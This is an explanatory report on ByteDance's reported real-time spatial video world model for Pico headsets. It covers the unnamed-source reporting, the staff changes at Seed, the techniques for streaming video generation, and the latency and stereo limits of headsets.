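# The launch and reception of ByteDance's real-time spatial video model

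## What a real-time spatial video model is, and who is building this one

ByteDance's real-time spatial video model is an unreleased AI system that would generate interactive virtual worlds for the company's Pico headsets and change them as the wearer speaks or moves. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a Bloomberg report of 7 September 2026, whose unnamed sources said the launch could come as early as October. On 11 October a presenter showed an unnamed ByteDance world model on stage, but ByteDance has not confirmed that it is the model Bloomberg described. On 2 December the company launched Seedance Space, a narrower product that generates 3D video for watching in a headset. The interactive model had no known public release as of 6 December 2026.

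### From a clip to a world

An ordinary video generator takes a prompt and returns a finished clip. Most current ones are diffusion models. Their developers train them on videos spoiled with random noise, and the model learns to estimate the noise. To make a new clip, the software fills a block of numbers the size of the whole clip with random values. The model estimates, in the light of the prompt, what part of the block is noise, and the software takes some of that estimate away. After a number of such rounds a coherent video remains, and only then does it play. (To save computing, the block usually holds a compressed version of the video, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.)

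All the frames take shape together, so in a 30-second clip at 24 frames per second, none of the 720 frames is finished before the others. This helps keep the clip consistent, since the ending can influence the opening. But the viewer can only watch, because the last frame already exists by the time the first is visible.

字母榜's *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026), a Chinese technology column about ByteDance's plans, gives the example of a viewer who wants to turn left. With a clip model, she has to request another clip in which the camera turns left, and wait for it. With a real-time world model, she presses a key or turns her head, and the model generates the next frames from that action and the frames she has already seen. The wall to her left, which no frame has shown, has to match the rest of the room. If she turns back, the window she started from should still be there. This last requirement is called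 consistency, and a model that generates its world as it goes can easily fail it.

A clip model samples all its frames at once from a distribution p(x₁, …, x_T | c), where c is the prompt. A real-time world model samples each new frame from p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}, a₁, …, a_t, c), where a_t is the user's action just before frame t. Many systems generate short blocks of frames instead of single frames, but otherwise work in much the same way. The model cannot work far ahead because the user has not yet taken the later actions, and it cannot repair frames that the user has already seen.

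Such a model has to do more than produce convincing pictures. 梦瑶 (2026), in *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」，这次真有点科幻了。。。*, uses the example of a cup. Video models can now fairly easily keep a cup's appearance steady through a clip. If somebody picks the cup up, puts it down or pushes it off the table, the model also has to track where it is and what it touches, and work out how it falls. A smooth video does not guarantee that the model maintains a stable state that an outside action can change. Some test evidence supports this. In July 2026 a team at Nanyang Technological University published Apple-π, a benchmark of how well video models follow physical laws, and the best model scored only 0.473. 李 (2026), in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型*, reports that the team attributed this to the models' reliance on surface visual patterns.

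The term "world model" is used loosely. 36Kr, a Chinese business news outlet, uses it for AI systems that understand and simulate physical or digital environments, a definition that covers training simulators for robots and self-driving cars as well as games. Wu Wei, who founded the start-up 流形空间, has warned that people are stretching the definition without limit, much as they once did with the metaverse. For ByteDance's project, it is enough to define a world model more narrowly, as a model that generates an environment and updates it in response to a user's actions. This excludes ordinary clip generators, however well they imitate physics.

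### Real-time, interactive, spatial

The phrase "real-time spatial video" packs several properties together, and press coverage tends to treat them as one.

Real-time generation means producing frames at least as fast as the screen shows them, and soon enough after a user's action to feel like a response. Frame rate is the number of new images per second, and latency is the delay between an action and the picture that reflects it. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A live television broadcast, for example, runs at a full frame rate but reaches viewers seconds late. Bloomberg's sources gave a frame rate of 20 frames per second and a latency of about 0.05 seconds.

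A system is interactive if the user's actions, such as a key press, a spoken instruction or a turn of the head, change what comes next.

"Spatial" can mean stereoscopic or three-dimensional. Stereoscopic video shows each eye a slightly different image, so the viewer perceives depth. A three-dimensional scene has a layout that stays consistent from different positions, so the viewer can walk around a chair and see its back. Stereoscopic video doesn't always allow this. In ordinary 180-degree video, for example, the viewer can look around the half-sphere in front of her, but the camera's position is fixed, so leaning sideways reveals nothing new behind the chair.

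A model can have any one of these properties without the others. A generator that streams endless video as fast as it plays, with no controls, is only real-time. One that responds to every command but needs a minute to compute each new view is interactive but not real-time. Google's Genie 3, the system ByteDance compares itself with, is real-time and interactive but produces a flat picture. Seedance Space, as described in Lignel (2026), *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset*, is spatial in the stereoscopic sense: it renders a 180-degree view with a separate image for each eye. ByteDance has not published a frame rate or maximum clip length for it.

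The launch publicity made the distinction harder to see. 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026) carries the official slogan, which invites users to generate something and step right into it. The headline of 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026) announces a hands-on test of making a "3D world" from one sentence. A reader could fairly take either to mean a place that reacts to its visitor, but the product makes video. The headset's specifications could also mislead. Its makers give an end-to-end delay of 10 milliseconds, but that figure is for the chip that handles cameras, tracking and the view of the real room, and doesn't measure how quickly a model can generate a new scene.

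### ByteDance, Seed and Pico

ByteDance is a Beijing company that Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded in 2012. It runs TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and The Information's *ByteDance* lists Liang as its chief executive. Zhang gave up that post in 2021. In his farewell letter, he named virtual reality, life science and scientific computing as fields that were only beginning to affect human life. 字母榜 treats the letter as advance notice of the world model, but that is generous hindsight, since 36Kr reports that ByteDance started on world models late, in 2024, and thought at the time that a lead in video was more urgent.

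Zhang has no day-to-day executive role, but people who spoke to Bloomberg said he personally oversees the project's development, coordinates the business units and steers computing capacity towards the work, according to The Star's syndicated text, *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). He has also shown interest in the underlying video technology. At a staff meeting in late July, according to 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026), he singled out ByteDance's video model as distinctive and technically ahead, and encouraged the researchers to build models with their own character instead of following other companies' leading models.

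Those researchers belong to Seed, ByteDance's AI research and model division, which Wu Yonghui leads. The fullest account of its world-model teams is a June 2026 report by 36Kr, available in English in Cheng's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*. Zhou Chang, who came from Alibaba in 2024, leads the research. In 2026, two groups working on robot models that combine vision, language and planned movement merged under him. A new group led by Fan Haoqi, formerly of Meta's AI research lab, also reports to him and works on 3D simulation for entertainment and games. Separately, the video team has been working on what it calls dynamic generation, in which a user changes a video's content and plot while it runs.

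It is not clear which of these efforts produced the model in Bloomberg's report. Its intended uses (games, live streams, short dramas) would suit Fan's group, but it is built on an existing video model, which sounds more like dynamic generation. Zhang was reportedly combining units, so the two efforts may well have merged since June.

Pico, which ByteDance bought in 2021, makes the headsets. Zhang reportedly went to Weifang in person to negotiate the purchase. Pico says it has released ten generations of products in ten years and served 2 million users and 13,000 business customers (辛, 2026, *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，构建虚实融合的智能空间体验*). That is tiny for ByteDance, whose chatbot, Doubao, has more than 200 million daily users, according to several of 36Kr's sources.

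Pico's newest headset, the PICO Space Pro, was due on 2 September 2026. On 24 August Pico moved it to the fourth quarter, saying that final testing had revealed an "exciting new opportunity" and that the software needed a major upgrade. Pico did not say what the opportunity was. The delay came two weeks before the Bloomberg report, so ByteDance may have wanted generated worlds on the headset at launch, but Seedance Space would explain the delay just as well.

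### Seedance 2.5, the starting point

Seedance is ByteDance's family of video generation models. Bloomberg's sources said that the interactive model builds on it, and ByteDance built Seedance Space on version 2.5, which Seed released on 31 July 2026. Version 2.5 is a clip generator that makes picture and sound together, up to 30 seconds at a time, twice the previous limit. According to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), a user can supply up to 50 reference files with a prompt: 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. The user can also edit a single moment of the resulting clip by timestamp.

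Two of Seedance's features come closer to a world model. One is guidance by a grey model, which Seed calls a "clay render". The user blocks out a scene with plain, untextured shapes and sets the poses, the paths of movement and the camera's route. Seedance then generates the finished video from this layout, so it does not have to invent one. The other feature is extension. Seedance can continue a clip it has made for another 30 seconds with the same characters and setting, and can repeat this over several rounds to reach a length of several minutes. A user who gives a new instruction each round already steers the video in 30-second steps. A real-time world model has to cut those steps to a fraction of a second and generate each one without making the user wait.

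People disagree about whether a video model is the right base for this. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, has argued that video generation is a very effective route to world models because it needs few assumptions about data, since the enormous stock of existing video can be used for training without special collection. Guo Tao, an investor whom Li interviewed in September, sees a technological generation gap between ByteDance's strengths in flat video feeds and real-time interaction in three dimensions. He pointed to a shortage of data on physical interaction in robotics and virtual reality, and to relatively little experience with physics simulation. Ordinary video shows what happened but usually doesn't record the actions that caused it, so a world model has to infer those actions from the footage or learn about them from other sources.

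Meanwhile, ByteDance plans to release the next version of Seedance before the end of the year, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

### Timeline, June to December 2026

- Early June: 36Kr reports that Wu Yonghui has told Seed to release at least one world model by the end of the year and to benchmark it against Genie 3.
- 31 July: Seed launches Seedance 2.5.
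- 24 August: Pico postpones its new headset from 2 September to the fourth quarter.
- 7 September: Bloomberg reports that ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model, with a launch possible in October. One of its sources cautions that the timing is uncertain and plans may change.
- 11 October: Tim, of the Chinese video channel 影视飓风, demonstrates an unnamed ByteDance world model at a Douyin Group technology show. 梦瑶 notes the next day that ByteDance has not formally released it.
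- 2 December: ByteDance launches Seedance Space together with the PICO Space Pro, and calls it the world's first immersive video generation model, as 李 (2026), in *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*, reports from the event.

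## What unnamed sources said about the project

Most of the inside information about ByteDance's world-model work comes from two news reports that relied on unnamed sources, one published by 36Kr in June 2026 and the other by Bloomberg on 7 September.

### Bloomberg's account

The Star reprints Bloomberg's text, so readers can check who said what. Bloomberg does not say how many people it spoke to or what their jobs are.

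| Claim | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Zhang Yiming personally oversees the model, coordinates the business units and steers computing capacity to it | More than one person |
| The launch could come as soon as October | More than one person, one of whom warned that the timing was uncertain and plans could change |
| The model builds on Seedance | More than one person |
| Users could create interactive virtual worlds for live streams, short dramas and games | More than one person |
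| Zhang sees it as a "flywheel" linking ByteDance's AI models, cloud computing, content platforms and Pico headsets | More than one person |
| It offers video at 20 frames per second with a latency of about 0.05 seconds | One person |
| The worlds respond to the voice or movements of a Pico user | None |
| The cloud does the heavy computing, so headsets can be simpler and cheaper | None |

The last two claims have no attribution, but they probably came from the same people, since news stories often drop the attribution once they have introduced their sources. Bloomberg does not say whether anyone had seen the model respond to voice and movement, the feature that would make it interactive.

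The claim that the model runs in the cloud explains much of the business case. A headset that generated worlds itself would need a powerful, expensive chip. If a data centre does that work, Pico can sell cheaper, simpler hardware. Bloomberg suggests that companies might then compete less on headset specifications and more on AI models, computing infrastructure and content distribution. 字母榜 points out that the cost moves to the data centre, where it grows with the number of people using the service at once.

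The same column describes how the flywheel might work. Seed's model would generate the worlds, the cloud business Volcano Engine would supply the computing, ByteDance's editing apps would make creation easier, Douyin would distribute the results, and Pico's headsets would let people enter them. This is the columnist's interpretation, and Bloomberg's sources gave much less detail.

The two performance figures come from the same person and may be the same figure, since at 20 frames per second each frame lasts 0.05 seconds. The source may have been describing how long the model takes to generate a frame, not the whole delay between a wearer's movement and the new picture, which also includes the trip to the data centre and back. Bloomberg does not say whether the figures describe a working system or a design target.

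### How the story spread

Other outlets repeated the story within hours. Constantin (2026) summarised it for the technology site The Next Web in *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* and said that the site had not verified it.

A short item in the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, appears to repeat Bloomberg's story. *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* (2026), published on 8 September, does not mention Bloomberg and says that the paper's own reporter "learned" of the model, which would normally suggest independent reporting. But it appeared 13 hours after 凤凰网科技 had published a Chinese version of Bloomberg's story, and the two describe the model in almost the same words. Both say that it builds on ByteDance's existing "cinema-grade" video model and will let users create interactive virtual worlds for live streams, short dramas and games, in that order.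 The item adds no facts to Bloomberg's account and does not describe its source. The reporter may have checked the story with a contact before publishing, but the item does not show this, so it should not count as confirmation.

Later reports also stated some claims more firmly. Bloomberg wrote that the launch could come "as soon as next month". Two days later 字母榜 wrote that ByteDance planned to launch the model the following month, though it added that the timing could change. In late October 字母榜 gave 20 frames per second as the current performance of ByteDance's world model, without saying that the number came from one unnamed person. It also treated Bloomberg's Pico project and the work 36Kr had described in June as the same project. They may well be, but neither outlet's sources said so.

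### What 36Kr reported in June

Cheng's English version of the 36Kr report lists four AI priorities for 2026. World models come first, followed by coding, keeping Seedance near the top of video generation, and making money from the chatbot Doubao. One person close to Seed said that coding was second only to world models in investment.

Several sources also told 36Kr that ByteDance had a larger training-data budget for world models than for any other type of model. The budget was an eight-figure sum in yuan, or about $1.5 million to $15 million, and had to cover robot models, long video and 3D data. A data supplier said ByteDance was spending three to four times as much as other companies, though a supplier may see only part of the market. The sum is small for ByteDance. A week before its world-model story, Bloomberg reported that the company had secured a $30 billion loan as it expanded in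 AI. Computing probably costs such a project far more than data does.

Wu Yonghui's year-end target, a world model benchmarked against Genie 3, is ambiguous. It could mean only that Seed would measure its model against Google's, but 字母榜 restated the goal as matching Genie 3's performance, which is much harder. Either way, the teams had until the end of December, so the target is compatible with an October launch but does not confirm one.

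A person close to Seed told 36Kr that Wu had repeatedly said in internal meetings that the results in world models and robotics fell short of expectations. 字母榜 suggests that this is why Zhang stepped in, which is plausible, but it cites no source for that.

Another member of Seed told 36Kr that internal tests as of early 2026 put ByteDance's world model about 10% behind the best in the world. The number is hard to interpret because 36Kr did not explain what the tests measured, which rival came first or what a 10% difference would look like to a user. Seed set up its group for entertainment and games only after the Lunar New Year in February. Its earlier groups worked on models for robots, so the tests may have involved a quite different kind of model from the one in Bloomberg's report.

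Two people on the data side added a warning about Seedance itself. They said it had reached a ceiling in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge mass of video, and would need cleaner data and more refined later training to keep improving. If the interactive model builds on Seedance, it may have inherited this problem. (They were speaking before version 2.5 came out.)

A second source for these internal details is hard to find. In late June, the business outlet Z Finance gave the same year-end goal and a similar data budget in *范浩奇* (2026), its profile of Fan Haoqi. But it credits the budget to "industry media", so it may be repeating 36Kr. 字母榜 was also repeating earlier reporting when it mentioned the 10% gap in October.

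### Robots and games

There is better evidence that a world-model project exists. In 2025, four people told The Information that Seed was developing a model that could generate realistic worlds for users to explore, like an immersive video game. They also said Zhou Chang was overseeing it.

36Kr's history of the teams does not quite fit The Information's account. According to Cheng, the small research group that ByteDance formed in 2025 worked on vision-language-action models for robots. Li Hang, the head of ByteDance AI Lab, led the work on simulated data, and the Seed researcher Wang Wenqian led the work on natural data. Neither line of work would produce a world for a player to explore. Perhaps Zhou had another project that 36Kr's sources left out, or perhaps The Information's sources were describing a goal that did not yet have its own team.

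By the spring of 2026, ByteDance had such a team, Fan's 3D simulation group. Both this group and the robot researchers reported to Zhou. Only Fan's group was working on a world model in the narrow sense, because a simulation produces the surroundings in which somebody moves, while a robot model produces movements.

According to Z Finance's profile, Fan spent seven years at Meta's AI research lab, where he worked on SlowFast, an influential system for recognising actions in videos, and MoCo, a method for learning from unlabelled images. He joined ByteDance at the end of 2023 and led BAGEL, an open-source model that both interprets and generates images. None of the projects in the profile is a real-time generator, so this would be a new kind of project for him. The profile also says that his group offered researchers 30% to 50% more than the market rate, and that a 50-person data-labelling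 team worked through the Lunar New Year holiday.

### Zhou Chang's departure

Zhou, who ran both lines, has reportedly left. In early June he had also taken over Seed's robotics team, according to the news summaries in DoNews' *字节Seed*. In August Seed created four new departments in its foundation-model team, as TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) also reported. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a column of 19 November, says that the reorganisation turned Zhou's original vision-language group into a data unit of the language-model organisation. A Seed insider is cited in the column as saying that Zhou had almost no core territory left.

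In late October a rumour spread that Zhou had resigned and would start a company. 第一财经's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅被曝离职？* (2026) reported that on 26 October a person close to ByteDance told the Shanghai news site The Paper that Zhou had not left. Red Star News got the same answer for *接近字节人士：核心AI研发负责人周畅没有离职* (2026). These denials did not really contradict the rumour, because someone who has resigned may stay for weeks.

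Five days later, on 31 October, Z Finance reported that Zhou Chang had left to found a company with backing from a leading dollar fund. The company would work on physical AI, meaning AI for machines that act in the real world. 凤凰网科技's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026) relayed the report and noted that ByteDance had not responded.

Zhou has probably left. In November 字母榜 and 钛媒体 both treated his departure as settled, but 字母榜 cites Z Finance and 钛媒体 names no source for it, so they add little evidence. 钛媒体 also says there had been at least two rumours of his leaving in two years. An insider joked that whenever Zhou wanted to go, he changed his mind within two weeks. This time, the column still described him as gone nearly three weeks after Z Finance's report.

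He would join more than ten core ByteDance people who, according to 小饭桌's *世界模型赛道挤满字节旧部* (2026), have left since 2023 to start firms in world models and related fields. One of them, Wang Changhu, founded the company behind PixVerse R1, a real-time world model.

Z Finance thought an employee from the TikTok team might take over Zhou's work. No report establishes who now supervises Fan's group. Zeng Yan's rise may matter more for the model Bloomberg described. She led Seedance's pretraining, and 凤凰网科技 reports that she had been taking over more of Zhou's responsibilities since the summer. 钛媒体 describes their approaches as opposites. Zhou started from language models and wanted one model to both understand and generate images and video. Zeng starts from diffusion models and believes in making them much larger. In late 2025 she argued for training a Seedance model with at least 200 billion parameters,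 when some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer, and Wu and Zhou both backed her. A world model that builds on Seedance would fit her approach, although no source says she works on one.

It is also uncertain whether the project has kept the resources that Bloomberg's sources described in September. In November, 字母榜 argued that the large AI companies were shifting computing capacity and budgets from image and video generation to agents, where growth is more visible. 钛媒体 cites reporting by the Chinese outlet 晚点 that ByteDance no longer has enough computing capacity to pursue many lines of research at once. Seedance itself looks fairly safe, since the same column says its overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months, but an experimental world model seems more vulnerable to cuts because it has no such income.

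### ByteDance's silence and a partial denial

A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. On 9 September, 李 reported in National Business Daily that there was still no official response and that an informed source had called some of the rumours untrue. 李 did not specify which ones. The source may have meant the date, the performance figures, Zhang's role or some detail circulating only in the Chinese market. The denial is therefore a reason to doubt each claim slightly, but it does not refute the account as a whole.

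ByteDance sometimes denies stories about this team. In July, according to DoNews, reports claimed that Seed's world-model team was exploring driverless delivery vehicles. The company said it had no self-driving business and was only doing frontier research in fields such as physical AI. The lack of a similar statement in September may mean Bloomberg was roughly right, or only that ByteDance did not want to discuss a coming product or did not mind the publicity.

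The evidence is strongest for the project's existence and aims. The Information, 36Kr and Bloomberg each spoke to several people, at different times, and all three heard about generated worlds for games or other entertainment. Some sources may have spoken to more than one outlet, but all three outlets are unlikely to have been wrong about the project's existence. Only Bloomberg reported the link to Pico headsets.

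Performance is much harder to establish from unnamed sources. Even an honest insider can report a laboratory record or a target as normal performance, and 20 frames per second means little without knowing the resolution, the network conditions and how long the world stays consistent. ByteDance never publicly committed to releasing the model in October, and the month ended without a public release.

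## What generating video for a headset in real time requires

Seedance makes clips, but ByteDance researchers have shown how to turn a clip generator into a real-time one. In *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted an 8-billion-parameter model to stream video at 24 frames per second for up to a minute while the user steers it. No known paper describes the reported model, so theirs is the best public guide to how ByteDance might have built it.

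### From a clip to a stream

*FastFrames* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, reports a wait of 30 seconds per clip for Wan 2.1, a small clip model, on one Nvidia B200 chip. To produce frames in order, Lin and colleagues changed their model's attention, the mechanism through which each part of a video draws on the other parts. Originally, every frame could draw on every other frame, including later ones. After the change, each frame draws only on itself and earlier frames, and each finished frame becomes input for the next.

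The model generates four frames at each step because it works on compressed video in which one unit stands for four ordinary frames. Training is easier when a model generates larger groups of frames, but the user waits longer for each group. Xie, Sun and colleagues at Stanford streamed generated video to a Quest 3 headset in groups of 12 frames (*Generated Reality*, 2026). At 11 frames per second, each group took more than a second to make, and the total delay was 1.4 seconds. *ABot-World-0* (2026) reports up to 16 frames per second on a single desktop graphics card, but a delay of 1.2 seconds between an action and the first frame that shows it.

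Each group would still need many rounds of noise removal. In training, the developers mix a clean compressed video z with random noise ε in proportion s, which gives z_s = (1 − s)z + sε, and the model learns to predict the difference v = ε − z. A perfect prediction would recover the video from pure noise in one step, since z = ε − v. But pure noise is compatible with countless videos, and the best single guess is close to their average, which is a blur. Ordinary diffusion therefore removes the noise in small steps.

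Distillation shortens the process by training a fast "student" model to reach in a few steps what a slow "teacher" reaches in many. Lin and colleagues distilled their model to a single step and got blurry video. They then added adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated video from real video while the generator learns to make video that is harder to tell apart. Blurry video is easy to identify as fake, so this training pushes the generator towards one sharp picture.

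One-step generation still produces defects, which Lin and colleagues found can stay in the scene for a long time because the discriminator also rewards continuity. *One-Forcing* (2026) later brought a one-step model close to a 50-step one on VBench, a standard set of automatic quality scores. The one-step model scored 83.76 on the standard test but only 78.52 on 20-second videos. *Any Forcing* (2026) also found that existing one-step methods deteriorate over long videos. Its own version runs at 21 to 25 frames per second on one H100, an older Nvidia chip.

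Reusing earlier computation also saves time. For each piece of a video, the network computes a "key" and a "value" that later frames use to draw on it. Software can store these in a "KV cache" instead of reprocessing all the earlier frames for each new one. But the cache grows with every frame, and so does the time needed to use it. Lin and colleagues therefore let each frame draw directly on only the last five seconds and the opening frame. At the higher of their two resolutions, memory limits forced them to halve the five-second window.

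If a viewer looks away from a window for ten seconds, the model can no longer directly use the frames that showed it, though some information may survive through the frames in between. This makes it harder to keep the scene consistent. Lin and colleagues list difficulty in maintaining the subject and the scene among their model's limitations.

Newer systems are designed to remember more without slowing down. *Wonder* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Adobe, keeps the whole history but selects a fixed number of relevant pieces for each step. *ReWorld* (2026) uses the camera's position to find old pieces to reuse. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) uses a conventional game engine to track the layout with crude shapes, while the model draws the finished picture over them. This is close to a live version of Seedance's clay render and might suit ByteDance well, although there are no reports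 that the company is trying it.

The model takes the user's action as an extra input at each step. For exploring a world, Lin and colleagues trained a separate version that takes the camera's position and direction, which a headset's tracking can supply. They describe each movement relative to the previous frame, so the numbers stay small however far the user travels. This version beat earlier camera-controlled models on three of six measures. But distillation can weaken this control. Xu and colleagues explain that common distillation methods don't directly train the student model to follow the camera input, so the camera's path in the video often drifts from the one the user asked for.

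Spoken instructions take longer. *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) breaks down the delay before a generated character answers speech. The language model's reply takes about 1.6 of the 2.6 seconds before the first frame, while generating and decoding the video takes only half a second.

Finally, small mistakes build up because every frame becomes input for the next. In ByteDance's one-minute tests, two other published systems and the company's own diffusion model all degraded badly after 20 to 30 seconds. The usual training method contributes to this because it supplies real earlier frames, so the model is not trained to continue from its own flawed ones. When Lin and colleagues used this method for adversarial training, the content drifted within a few frames, so they had to make the model continue from its own output during training.

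Long training videos are scarce too, since the average unbroken shot in most datasets lasts only 8 seconds. Lin and colleagues therefore had the model generate videos of up to about a minute, which the discriminator evaluated in segments of around 10 seconds. This raised the frame-quality score on one-minute videos from 57.92 to 62.16, compared with training on 10 seconds alone. But a discriminator that evaluates only ten seconds at a time can't detect that a door has moved from where it was a minute earlier. In a five-minute trial, the model still produced video, but with visible artefacts.

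### ByteDance's published speed and the reported one

Lin and colleagues' model ran at 24.8 frames per second with a latency of 0.16 seconds on one H100 at 736 × 416 pixels. At 1280 × 720, it needed eight H100s to reach 24.2 frames per second with a latency of 0.17 seconds. Each latency is the time the model takes to generate one group of four frames (4 ÷ 24.8 ≈ 0.16).

Bloomberg's source gave a figure of 0.05 seconds, less than a third of that. An improvement of this size is plausible. Chou and colleagues examined the fastest comparable model they could find, which took 272 milliseconds per group of four frames. Removing noise took 30% of that time. More than half went to the decoder that turns compressed video into pixels, and the rest to updating the cache. Their own model, which used a simpler decoder, a small network for the cache and faster code, took 36 milliseconds on one B200 at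 832 × 480 pixels. A larger version with 14 billion parameters took 45 milliseconds on eight B200s.

Chou and colleagues believe their model is the first of its kind to respond in under 50 milliseconds. Their paper appeared in November 2026, so ByteDance was slightly ahead of published research in September if Bloomberg's figure described a working system rather than a target. Chou and colleagues chose 50 milliseconds because studies of computer use have found that people begin to notice a delay at roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds. They also express it as 20 responses per second, and Bloomberg's source gave the same two figures.

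A model that generated groups of four frames at exactly 20 frames per second would have a latency of 0.2 seconds. To reach 0.05 seconds, it would have to generate frames one at a time or generate each group four times faster than it plays. With faster groups, a command that arrived just as a group began to play might still take 0.2 seconds to have an effect, unless the software discarded frames it had already made.

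ByteDance's 2026 publications offer only hints about what came next. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), its technical report from April, describes a clip generator. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), from the same month, continues Lin's work on adversarial training. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) lists a Haoqi Fan as an author alongside Lin and Yang. This is very probably the Fan Haoqi who leads Seed's 3D simulation group. If so, he has worked with two of the people behind the real-time method. That makes the method a natural candidate for his group's world model, though it doesn't show that the group uses it.

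### Fifty milliseconds in a headset

At 20 frames per second, a new frame has to be ready every 50 milliseconds. A 90 Hz display refreshes about every 11 milliseconds, so each generated frame has to last for about 4.5 refreshes. Without correction, the scene would move with the wearer's head for that long and then jump.

A head turning at 100 degrees per second moves 5 degrees in 50 milliseconds. Pico promised 40 to 45 pixels per degree for a headset it was then calling Project Swan, according to Hypebeast's *Pico's Project Swan XR Headset Targets Apple's Vision Pro*. At 40 pixels per degree, a picture that took 50 milliseconds to appear would be 200 pixels out of place.

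| Delay | Head turns by | Picture is off by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms, often given as the limit for comfort | 2° | 80 pixels |
| 50 ms, Bloomberg's figure | 5° | 200 pixels |
| 160 ms, Lin and colleagues on one H100 | 16° | 640 pixels |
| 1.4 s, Xie and colleagues | 140° | 5,600 pixels |

If the 0.05 seconds is only the time needed to make a frame, the real delay is longer. A movement just after the model starts a frame can't affect the picture until the next frame. The delay then varies between 50 and 100 milliseconds and averages 75, not counting network delay.

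People notice much shorter delays than this. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset built at Meta that shows the real room through cameras with a delay of 2 milliseconds. The researchers then added delay and asked people to catch balls thrown by a machine. Across two studies with 57 participants, people preferred delays of 2 and 14.3 milliseconds to 23 and 29, and in the second study they caught the ball best at 2. Catching a real ball is a demanding test because the hand has to meet the ball on time even when the display shows it late. A fully generated world has no real ball to catch, so somewhat longer delays may be acceptable there. But delay can still create a mismatch between what wearers see and their sense of balance, which is a major cause of motion sickness.

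Penner and colleagues report that most headsets on sale have delays of 30 to 60 milliseconds. People can use them despite the delay partly because the headset predicts where the head will be, and partly because of reprojection.

### What reprojection can and cannot hide

Just before the display refreshes, the headset checks the position of the head again and shifts the latest frame to match. In the example above, it would slide the picture by 200 pixels so that the wall stayed in place. The model doesn't have to generate a new frame for this, so the view can follow a turning head 90 times a second even if the world updates only 20 times a second. The 10-millisecond delay that 智东西 gives for the PICO Space Pro matters mainly here, because fast tracking helps the headset make this correction.

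The standard method, asynchronous timewarp, corrects only for rotation, as *Masking Judder in Foveated Rendering with Phase-Shifted Noise* (2026) notes. Walking is harder to correct for because near objects shift more than distant ones. A head moving sideways at 1 metre per second travels 5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, which should shift a cup half a metre away by almost 6 degrees but a wall 5 metres away by only about half a degree. No single shift of the picture is right for both, and the frame doesn't contain the strip of wall that comes into view from behind the cup.

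Moving objects cause a similar problem. A falling cup appears to stop in midair until the model's next frame arrives, even if the view of the room turns smoothly. Another technique, asynchronous spacewarp, estimates how things are moving and extrapolates every other frame. It can continue the cup's fall briefly, but it can't show that the wearer has caught the cup until the model generates the catch.

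The reported latency matters less for looking around than for walking, touching and giving commands. But looking around requires the model to generate frames that extend beyond the visible view. If the viewer turns 5 degrees before the next frame arrives, the last frame must already contain the 5-degree strip this reveals, so a longer delay requires a wider margin.

### Two eyes and far more pixels

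Chou and colleagues' frames are 832 pixels wide, so one stretched across 90 degrees of view would have only about 9 pixels per degree. Filling a 90-by-90-degree view at 40 pixels per degree takes 3,600 × 3,600 pixels, or about 13 million, for each eye. The total for both eyes is 65 times the number in one of their frames. The model doesn't have to generate all of them from scratch, because a separate upscaling stage can add detail. *EPIC* (2026) uses such a stage to produce 4K stereoscopic video covering all directions, but upscaling takes up part of the 50 milliseconds.

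A headset needs a view for each eye. Generating both in full roughly doubles the computation, and the views must be consistent with each other. A method that takes less computation is to generate one view, estimate how far away everything is, shift the pixels accordingly (reprojection) and have another model fill the gaps. *StereoWorld* (2025) calls such pipelines fragile and instead trains a video model to produce the right-eye view directly from the left. Near objects, which a wearer is most likely to reach for, become visibly distorted when the second view relies on reprojection alone, as *From Mono to Stereo* (2026) shows for a different kind of 3D rendering.

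Stereoscopic video suitable for training is also scarce. This weakens Tan Dai's argument, which relies on the amount of existing video, because most of that video shows only a single view.

Real-time stereo video is possible in at least a limited form. *Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the company Shengshu, describes a system that converts a live generated stream into left-eye and right-eye views and sends them to a headset. The paper presents this as a test of feasibility. The system generates digital characters and edits existing video, so it does not have to generate a scene that the wearer can walk through, which is a harder problem.

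### The network and the bill

The reported model runs in the cloud, so the network adds delay. Bloomberg does not say, in the text published by The Star, whether the 0.05 seconds includes it. The headset has to send the wearer's movements to a data centre, which has to compress the new picture and send it back for the headset to decode. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 1,000 kilometres away adds at least 10 milliseconds for the round trip. Wi-Fi, routing and compression add more. If these additions totalled 30 milliseconds, the average delay would rise from 75 to 105 milliseconds, and a turning head would move more than 10 degrees in that time.

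To fit the whole loop into 50 milliseconds, ByteDance would need nearby data centres and a model that took perhaps 20 or 30 milliseconds per frame. None of the published systems described here is that fast, even at low resolution, so the 50-millisecond figure is more likely to describe generation alone.

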